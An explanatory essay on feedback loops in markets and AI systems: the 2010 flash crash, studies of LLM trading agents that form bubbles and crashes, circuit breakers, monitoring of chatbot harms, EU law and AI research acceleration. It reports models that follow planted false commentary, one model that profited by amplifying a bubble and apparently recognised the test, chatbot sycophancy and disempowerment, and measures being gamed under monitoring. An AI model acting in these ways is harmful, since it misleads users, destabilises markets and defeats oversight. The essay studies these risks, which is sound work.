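Trading programs respond to each other much faster than a chatbot and its user do. Each order can move the price, and other programs may react to the new price within a fraction of a second. A trader who buys after a fall because a share now looks cheap damps the fall by pushing the price back up, while one who sells because the price is falling amplifies the fall by pushing it down further. Most markets contain both types of trader, and the balance between them can change within minutes.

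### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous that afternoon because of the Greek debt crisis. By 14:30 New York time, standing offers to buy E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report by staff of the two US market regulators:

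| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41–14:44 | The price falls about 3%; high-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 |
| 14:45:13–14:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
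| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 14:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 15:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program created a feedback loop. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when high-frequency traders raised the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. If each contract it sold led to h contracts of trading, the loop's gain was 0.09·h, and selling would have kept accelerating at any h above about 11. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had sold that many once before, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took account of price and time, and it had taken more than five hours.

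The selling alone can't explain the crash, though. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the pause began, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 14:51, while the price was rising quickly. The difference was the number of buyers. At the low point, standing offers to buy were below 1% of their level that morning.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examines the records of every E-mini account on the day of the crash and the three days before. High-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as before it. They tended to buy within seconds of a price rise and sell within seconds of a fall. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000. An inspector looking for unusual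 behaviour among high-frequency traders would probably have found nothing, because they had traded the same way when there were enough buyers to make it harmless.

The cause of the crash is still disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues cite one study arguing that the usual link between futures and share prices broke down, and another that found abnormal order flow in the hours before the crash. The data firm Nanex says the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but a later study found that half of its orders were of that kind. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with placing large sell orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but it remains unclear how much those orders contributed to the crash.

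### Why correlation matters more than skill

A market can turn many poor judgements into a good price if the errors cancel out. Suppose that N traders each misjudge a share's value by an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has N variance terms of σ² and N(N−1) covariance terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

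σ²·[1/N + (1−1/N)·ρ]

With 100 traders and no correlation, the variance of the average error is 0.01σ², so the average is typically wrong by a tenth as much as one trader. With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ², and the average is wrong by about 55% as much as one trader. The average of the 100 traders is then only as accurate as that of about 3.3 independent ones. Adding a million more would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below ρσ².

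Skill reduces σ², but a rise in correlation can easily cancel the benefit. Suppose better models halve each trader's variance but raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3. For 100 traders, the variance of the average rises from 0.109 to 0.154 times the original σ², so the price becomes less accurate even though every trader has improved.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for this pattern in seven language models. They gave each model 64 trading scenarios, subtracted the part of its orders explained by a linear response to the gap between price and true value, and compared what remained across the 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general benchmarks were more correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several suppliers may not add much diversity. The variance of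 the average remainder could not fall below 0.010, however many models were included, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even a very large number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

This is decent evidence that capable models act alike, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder can include sensible reactions to a price trend or an analyst's view. Weaker models may also give noisier answers, which would lower their correlation with every other model even if they shared the same tendencies. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they contain less information than 21 independent measurements.

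### When every trader reads the same false commentary

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. LLM traders shared the market with "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and the price moved in proportion to the average order.

More LLM traders brought the price closer to its true value. In the simplest version of such a market, each trader orders λ shares for every dollar of mispricing, and the price moves by δ dollars for each share in the average order. Each round then closes a fraction δ·λ of the gap, as in the example of the moderators with fresh figures. Stronger reactions close the gap faster, until they are strong enough to overshoot. In markets with no noise traders, the average error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which reacted most strongly, and about $2.10 with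 Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model that reacted least strongly.

The researchers then gave every LLM trader the same eight false comments in each round, all asserting that the value signal was 25–30% too high. The average error now grew with the share of LLM traders, and reached five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. The proportion of orders that moved the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Sonnet.

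This looks more like damping around the wrong target than a runaway process. If all traders believe the value is 27.5% lower than the signal indicates, they will push the price down to that level and hold it there. They then make small corrections in both directions, which would explain why roughly half of the orders were "right".

The experiment also doesn't test the claim about capability directly. Each simulated market used only one LLM, so correlation between different models did not affect the result. The comments contained instructions for the traders to use the lower estimate, and each condition had only three runs.

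### Models that form bubbles

No one needs to spread false information for prices to go wrong. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment with 15 language models in place of people. In each of 50 periods, six agents forecast the next period's price, and the software set the current price at

(average forecast + 3)/1.05

where 3 is the dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. Raising every forecast by 1 raises the price by about 0.95, so the market itself passes on almost all of a change in expectations.

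What happens next depends on how the agents forecast. They have to forecast the price for period t+1 before they know the price for period t. If they expect the latest known price to persist, any gap from 60 shrinks by about 5% per period. But if they expect the latest known change to repeat in each of the next two periods, the gap x follows

x(t) = [3·x(t−1) − 2·x(t−2)]/1.05

and eventually grows by about 80% per period, until it reaches the experiment's upper limit of 1,000 on forecasts.

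When all six agents used the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, which the study defined as at least three periods in a row with a price above 300. Three models, including Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or near 60. The other seven did neither. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets.

Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models, only two of which formed bubbles by themselves. About half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, and 12% of runs were fairly calm in the first half but became unstable later.

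They also put a single Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, which do form bubbles. Both newcomers started by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend, with different effects on the bubble:

| Sixth agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak until price has halved |
|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |
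| GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash made the bubble's rise and fall steeper, while GPT-5 Mini made them more gradual, but neither prevented the bubble. A test of each model on its own would have classified both as stabilising.

Gemini-3-Flash tried to predict the other agents' forecasts and earned an average of 535 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents around it. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than the 406 earned by the agents around it. If the same holds in real markets, firms that choose agents by their profits will tend to pick the ones that amplify feedback. But Gemini-3-Flash recognised the experiment and sometimes referred to the price equation, which nobody had given it, so part of its advantage may have come from its training data.

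### How many agents make a crash?

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) asked three newer models to manage a position of 300 shares. After one unconfirmed headline about an accounting investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without a headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek often sold after large price falls if it was already losing money.

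The researchers put agents with these measured responses into a simulated market for a $100 share. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. "Value traders" bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. The study counted a fall of at least 5% within the hour as a flash crash. The results with DeepSeek agents were:

| Agents | Runs that crashed after a false headline | Average fall in a crash like that of 2010 |
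|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.2% |
| 200 | 92% | 13.8% |
| 400 | 100% | 17.3% |
| 800 | 100% | 23.7% |

Much of the price fall after the headline came from how fast the agents sold. Four hundred agents together own 120,000 shares. When an ordinary selling program sold that many shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, the calculated price fall needed for value traders to buy them all was about $2.50, and the simulated fall was $2.60. If the agents sell within four minutes, or 500 shares a second, the same calculation gives a fall of about $6.25. The average fall was larger, at 9.6%, because the agents sold in blocks of 300 shares and each sale moved the price more as the market became volatile.

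The headline crash can happen without a feedback loop. Luna's agents ignored price changes but still caused the crash because they all reacted to the same news. In the linear equation, this would be a large outside push u with no increase in the gain g. DeepSeek's agents also sold when prices fell, which added a loop. With 300 of them, the ordinary selling program became a flash crash in 94% of runs, whereas Luna's agents had no effect on it. Checking the news against a second source stopped the headline crash but did not affect the loop.

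The threshold is less fixed than it appears from these numbers. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of headline runs rather than in every one. Mixing the three models made almost no difference after the headline, because all three sold. 1,500 agents still crashed a market five times as deep every time. That number is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and run on the same model.

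### What simulated markets leave out

The value traders in Wang and Saxena's simulated market never panic or run out of money. In the 2010 flash crash, real buyers withdrew as prices fell, so a real crash could go deeper than the simulated one. But large investors might also buy bargains faster than the simulated traders do.

None of the three markets includes investors who trade with borrowed money. Such investors may have to sell when prices fall, which adds another amplifying loop. Each market also has only one asset, so a price fall can't spread from one asset to another, as it did from futures to shares in 2010.

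Trading costs are often missing too. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested LLM traders in backtests, simulations or live markets, and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs. Costs would discourage some trades, both stabilising and destabilising. The simulations are therefore good evidence that certain mechanisms can work, but we still don't know how many agents would crash a real market.

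### When does a pause damp?

The five-second pause of 2010 is the best-known apparent success of a circuit breaker. The exchange's software is designed to pause trading when a chain of automatic orders would carry the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could place and cancel orders but no trades took place, and an auction then set the opening price. According to the official report, selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. But IFM (2011), an education body for the futures industry, points out that the pause began exactly when the contract reached its low for the day. This one event can't show whether the price would have risen without the pause.

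Other pauses made matters worse that afternoon. Many firms' trading systems stop automatically after large price moves so that staff can check for errors. Pausing is sensible for one firm, but when many paused at about 14:45, they removed buyers from the market for individual shares. Some shares traded at a penny, including Accenture's, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange and had an interest in defending it. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some shares, but orders moved to other venues where there may have been fewer buyers.

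Pausing some traders tends to damp a price fall if they are selling and amplify it if they are buying. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that freezes AI agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the model's output. It reduced the average fall after the false headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The rule works well there because the agents are mostly selling while the value traders keep buying. If AI agents supplied most of the buying, the same rule could remove buyers from the market, as happened in 2010.

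The effect of a loss limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. In the same simulation, stopping an agent from trading after a 3% loss helped. But when the agent instead sold its shares at that point, as a stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

A pause can also come too late or not at all. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 simulated runs with the false headline, this rule never started a pause, because the agents sold over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. The right length for a pause also depends on the traders. Five seconds may be enough for fast algorithms to reset, but it is too short for an LLM agent that takes four minutes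 to decide.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Traders who expect a trading pause may rush to sell before it starts, which is known as the magnet effect. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both limits that afternoon. On 7 January, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening, and reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that night.

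Other things were also pushing prices down that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But it is hard to explain why the last two percentage points of the fall came so fast unless traders were rushing to sell. Later that month, with no circuit breaker in place, the index fell by about 5% on one day and 6% on another without reaching 7%.

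Suppose, for illustration, that each one-point fall in the index leads worried investors to bring forward sales that lower it by another half a point. The gain is then 0.5, and a shock of one point becomes a fall of two. In China, where the two limits were two points apart, that would have been enough to take the index from the first to the second. US rules pause trading for 15 minutes after falls of 7% and 13%, and close the market only at 20%. With the same gain, a shock of three points would be needed to take the index from the first US limit to the second, and reaching the second would stop trading for only another 15 minutes. US investors therefore have less reason to hurry, so the gain is probably lower there.

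Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, the prospect of a halt lowers prices, raises volatility and makes the market more likely to hit the limit. In the US, however, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. This evidence is modest because there was no comparison group and the index closed below the 7% level on three of the four days.

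A trading-halt rule is therefore more likely to damp price swings if the pause is short, the next limit is far from the current price and trading stops on every venue at once. The pause should also allow time for new information or new buyers to arrive. If AI agents still rely on the same false headline when trading resumes and place the same orders, the pause has only delayed their sales.

### What supervisors can't yet measure

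In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said that trading models might learn to profit from instability and help to cause it. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank warned again in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and that Democrats on a US House committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board when discussing the risk that similar models will make firms' behaviour more uniform and harder to supervise.

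The risks described in these warnings are still poorly measured. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. It described gaps in the data and a lack of common definitions, and looked most closely at firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

Supplier concentration is useful to know, but it is a poor substitute for measuring correlation if capable models from different companies behave alike. Adoption surveys also fail to measure correlation. One hundred firms that use AI would give the same answers whether the correlation between their errors was 0 or 0.3, but the variance of their average error would be about 31 times as large at 0.3. Ross and colleagues call for audits that measure correlation across whole populations of models.

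Order records alone wouldn't be enough to show whether AI traders are steadying or destabilising a market, because estimates of how much trading triggers further trading depend heavily on assumptions about outside news, and slower recovery from shocks doesn't reliably precede crashes. Supervisors would also need to know which orders come from AI agents, which models and news feeds those agents use, and how often they make decisions.

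## What should be monitored, by whom, and how fast?

Even a supervisor with complete records can act too late. Suppose a chatbot has drawn 0.1% of its users into a harmful pattern, and that share doubles every three days. If the response comes three weeks after the measurement, the share will have doubled seven times, to about 13%.

In general, if a pattern affects a share x of users at the time of measurement and doubles every D days, then after a delay of T days it affects

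x·2^(T/D)

To keep it below some limit L, the company needs a total delay of less than

D·log₂(L/x)

The delay runs from the measurement until the remedy takes effect, so it includes processing the data, deciding whether the alarm is real, agreeing on a remedy and releasing it. With x = 0.1%, D = 3 and a limit of 1%, the company has ten days. If processing its logs takes four days, it has six left for the other steps.

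Each tenfold reduction in the share of users affected when a pattern is detected adds a fixed amount of time. Catching the pattern at 0.01% of users instead of 0.1% adds another ten days, but it takes a larger sample. If a share x of users is affected, a monitor must check about 3/x users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, which is 3,000 users at 0.1% and 30,000 at 0.01%. Halving the loop's doubling time halves the time available.

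The doubling time depends on the loop gain g and on how long one round takes:

D = (length of a round)·ln 2/ln g

The length of a round is often much easier to determine than the gain, so it is a sensible basis for deciding how often to measure. A remedy that leaves the gain above 1 slows the pattern's growth but doesn't stop it. By the formula, cutting the gain from 1.05 to 1.02 lengthens the doubling time from 14 rounds to 35.

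### What should a monitor record?

Early growth looks much the same in stable and unstable loops, so monitoring requires more than a count of cases. The most direct addition is a standing experiment, in which a company permanently adds a little random noise to its outputs and re-estimates the gain every week. The company could then see the gain rise from, say, 0.7 to 0.8 before it reached 1. Loops that move everyone together need a different experiment, such as small changes to the whole system on random days.

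The similarity of decisions across systems matters when many companies use AI for the same task. Suppose two employers' filters each reject 60% of the same pool of applicants. If the filters were independent, 36% of applicants would fail both. If 55% fail both, the filters' decisions have a correlation of about 0.79. With ten such filters, 0.6% of applicants would fail all of them if the filters were independent, compared with 60% if they were identical. Some agreement is natural because some applicants are unqualified, so the useful measure is how much more the filters agree than human recruiters do, or than the filters did a year earlier.

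A monitor should also track how much AI output comes back as input. AI detectors give very different estimates of how much of the web is AI-written, but a developer can compare incoming text with a record of what its own models wrote. Exact matching misses edited text, so it gives only a lower bound on the share that is recycled. This share doesn't measure the feedback gain, because a large amount of recycled text may do little harm if someone has checked it.

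A monitor can record how long the system takes to recover from shocks, such as an outage or the removal of a feature. Shocks of known size are best, because slower recovery in ordinary records has been an unreliable warning.

Basir describes such monitoring as the observer in a control loop, with interventions as the control inputs. Limits set in advance trigger a review or a return to an earlier version. In a medical triage system, for example, the trigger might be a gap between groups in the share of serious cases that the system misses. Setting the limit beforehand shortens the delay before a response, because nobody has to negotiate it while the pattern is growing. But the control loop has a gain and a delay of its own, so an automatic response that is too strong can overshoot.

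### How sensitive should the alarm be?

Suppose a classifier normally flags about 100 conversations in every 100,000 each day, with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm set at 130 flags in one day would rarely be false, but it could miss a small, lasting rise. A cumulative sum adds up evidence of such a rise across days. To look for a rise to 110, the analyst subtracts 105 (halfway between 100 and 110) from each day's count and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The company raises an alarm when the total passes 50.

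| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged conversations | 108 | 96 | 112 | 118 | 109 | 121 | 117 |
| Running total | 3 | 0 | 7 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 52 |

The alarm sounds on day 7, although no single day came near 130.

The right threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and delays do. If the daily noise is independent and roughly normal, a threshold of 50 gives a false alarm about every 930 days and takes about ten days to detect a lasting rise of 10. A threshold of 40 gives a false alarm about every 340 days and takes about eight days. Over a year, the lower threshold adds about 0.7 false alarms and saves two days on each real rise. If the company expects one real rise a year, the lower threshold is better when a day's delay does more than about a third as much harm as a false alarm. If real rises are rarer, a day's delay has to do proportionally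 more harm to justify the lower threshold.

A pattern that doubles every three days grows 59% in two days, so a low threshold will often be worthwhile if the first response is mild. A company could have someone read a sample of conversations at a threshold of 40 and restrict the feature only at 50. Real data will produce more false alarms than these figures imply, because busy days tend to follow one another. The company should therefore set its thresholds by running the rule on old records from quiet periods.

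### What happens when people know the measure?

People change their behaviour when a measure has consequences for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the clearest recent figures. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so someone who monitored Astra alone would have seen much stronger damping than occurred overall.

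Limits on a whole industry could have the same problem. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), says that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of that second stage. While they waited, they could also find better ways to train.

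A published alarm can also cause the event it is meant to warn about. Investors in China apparently rushed to sell before the circuit breaker closed the market, and users who expect a chatbot to lose a feature might use it more heavily in the last few days. Outsiders can't check a secret rule, so it may be better to publish the rule and keep a second measure that nobody is rewarded for improving. If a company trains its chatbot to score well on a sycophancy classifier, people should also read a random sample of conversations every month. If the score improves but the conversations don't, the classifier is no longer a good measure of sycophancy.

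### Who can see the whole loop?

Companies hold nearly all the data on conversations, rankings and training, though some publish summaries. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. A single estimate like this doesn't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

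Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used a language model to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude while limiting what people could see of them. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the chatbot would distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The most common severe risk was a distorted picture of reality, found in roughly one in 1,300. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters.

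The study found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. A feedback loop through training on user approval would need this link. The share of such conversations also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the historical data came from conversations that users had rated, so a change in who gives ratings could explain the rise. The study measured risk within conversations and didn't follow people over months, so it can't show whether one such conversation makes the next more likely.

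Many feedback loops pass through several companies, and no single company can see the whole loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who can act. A company that runs every agent in an insurance-claims pipeline can inspect or stop them all. In a shared marketplace, a company depends on rules that the members have agreed. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and some failures appear only across a whole population of them. The hiring loop mostly falls in this last group because it runs through applicants' tools, job sites and thousands of employers.

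### What does EU law provide?

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders the strongest right to data. This right covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or mental health. Under detailed rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, they may request data such as records of what people saw and the results of A/B tests. Article 40 also covers public data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

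These rights cover data that a platform already has, and don't let researchers run experiments. If a platform has never randomised anything, its records have all the problems of observational data. The Act also requires the platforms to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must consider recommender systems in these assessments, but they needn't estimate any loop's gain.

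Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, including, where relevant, data on its interaction with other AI systems.

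Neither duty applies yet. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but a postponement agreed in 2026 moved it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, ordinary recommendation feeds and general chatbots will mostly fall outside the high-risk category. Article 15 may also not cover a model that stays fixed after release if its developer trains the next version on data that the released one influenced.

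Most of these procedures are too slow for a fast loop. The table applies the delay formula to a pattern that starts at 0.1% of users:

| Delay | Example | Share reached, doubling every 3 days | Share reached, doubling every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update, counted from release | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| 15 days | AI Act's usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 3.2% | 0.14% |
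| 16 weeks | Time a national regulator has to decide on a researcher's request for data | its ceiling | 1.3% |
| 1 year | Interval between a platform's risk assessments | its ceiling | its ceiling |

The company has to catch feedback loops that double within days. Regulators and researchers are better placed to study slow ones. They are also better placed to check beforehand that the company has an alarm, a tested way to withdraw a feature, and someone with the authority to use it.

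### Can people agree on the signs in advance?

Several proposals would make that checking easier. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by Bommasani and colleagues, maps which datasets, models and products depend on which others. The first version covered 262 of them, from 63 organisations. Such a map can show that a hundred apps share one model, and therefore where a single update could affect many systems at once. It doesn't show how similarly the apps behave.

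*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert and colleagues, proposes a document that developers keep updating after release. In it, they state what the system optimises, what they expect to happen and which observations would make them revise the system. For a feed, developers might predict that giving comments more weight will leave the share of angry posts unchanged. If the share later rose, that would count against the design, and nobody could easily claim the rise was expected.

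*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) suggests a way to choose warning signs for major changes caused by AI. Experts list milestones on the way to a change, draw arrows to show which milestones make others possible, and pick as "canaries" the ones that many others depend on. The method can direct attention to a development before any harm is measurable, but it relies on the experts' judgement about these dependencies, and the paper presents it as a prototype.

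Anthropic has adopted a warning sign for AI that speeds up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to automated research, and not to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. The cause of a speed-up is much harder to establish than the speed-up itself.

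### When does AI research speed itself up?

AI research is a useful test case for monitoring because companies and outside evaluators now publish figures on several parts of the feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. Better models do more research work, more work raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second link may be weak because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

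Progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. To see which side wins, let one step of progress be a doubling of the capability that researchers get from a given amount of computing power. Suppose that each doubling

- multiplies research labour by 2^s, because the models are more useful
- multiplies the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^d, because ideas are harder to find.

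Suppose also that, with computing power fixed, doubling labour multiplies effective effort by 2^a. After each doubling, the speed of progress then changes by a factor of

2^(s·a − d)

Progress speeds itself up only if s·a is greater than d, meaning that the extra research that better models make possible outweighs the rising difficulty.

With the invented values s = 1.5 and a = 0.5, s·a is 0.75. If d is 0.6, each doubling takes about 90% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about ten times as long as the first, so some limit would have to stop the acceleration. If d is 0.9, each doubling takes 11% longer than the last. AI still helps a great deal, but progress slows unless companies keep adding computing power or staff.

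### What do the 2026 figures show?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models. In January, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023.

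A constant doubling time would mean steady exponential growth. The fall from 4.3 months to 3.6 is modest evidence of acceleration, because the newer estimate uses new, harder tasks. METR (2026) explained in March that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At the current pace, a factor of two is 3.6 months of progress.

The change in pretraining loss looks more dramatic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures Pachocki published for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

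AI's help with research could explain the break, but so could a backlog. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power could have taken effect together once it solved the problem. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems fair given how closely the timing fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises doubts about the measurement, because the test data were few and OpenAI's models split text into units differently, though he doubts that this explains the shape of the curve.

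Loss and capabilities can also change separately. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss departed from its trend but two capability indexes didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

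OpenAI's measurements of its own agents come closer to capturing the first link in the loop. A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

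Task success overstates how much agents speed up research. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, the remaining 54% would limit the speed-up to 1.85 times. The agents' tasks are also the ones researchers chose to give them, and that choice changes as the agents improve. In OpenAI's September figures, agents already ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the number of experiments rose while the supply of computing power was also growing.

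### Why faster progress doesn't establish the gain

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

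Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping its competitors. METR's access still made a difference. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic risk report without that access and concluded that the evidence, including a small staff survey, did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research.

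Cotra argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on methods. If growth in compute doesn't accelerate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally (a = 0.5 in the formula), labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten because the easier ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

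The doubling may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later. METR's redacted evidence may rule this out, but the public trend can't. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks, since Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

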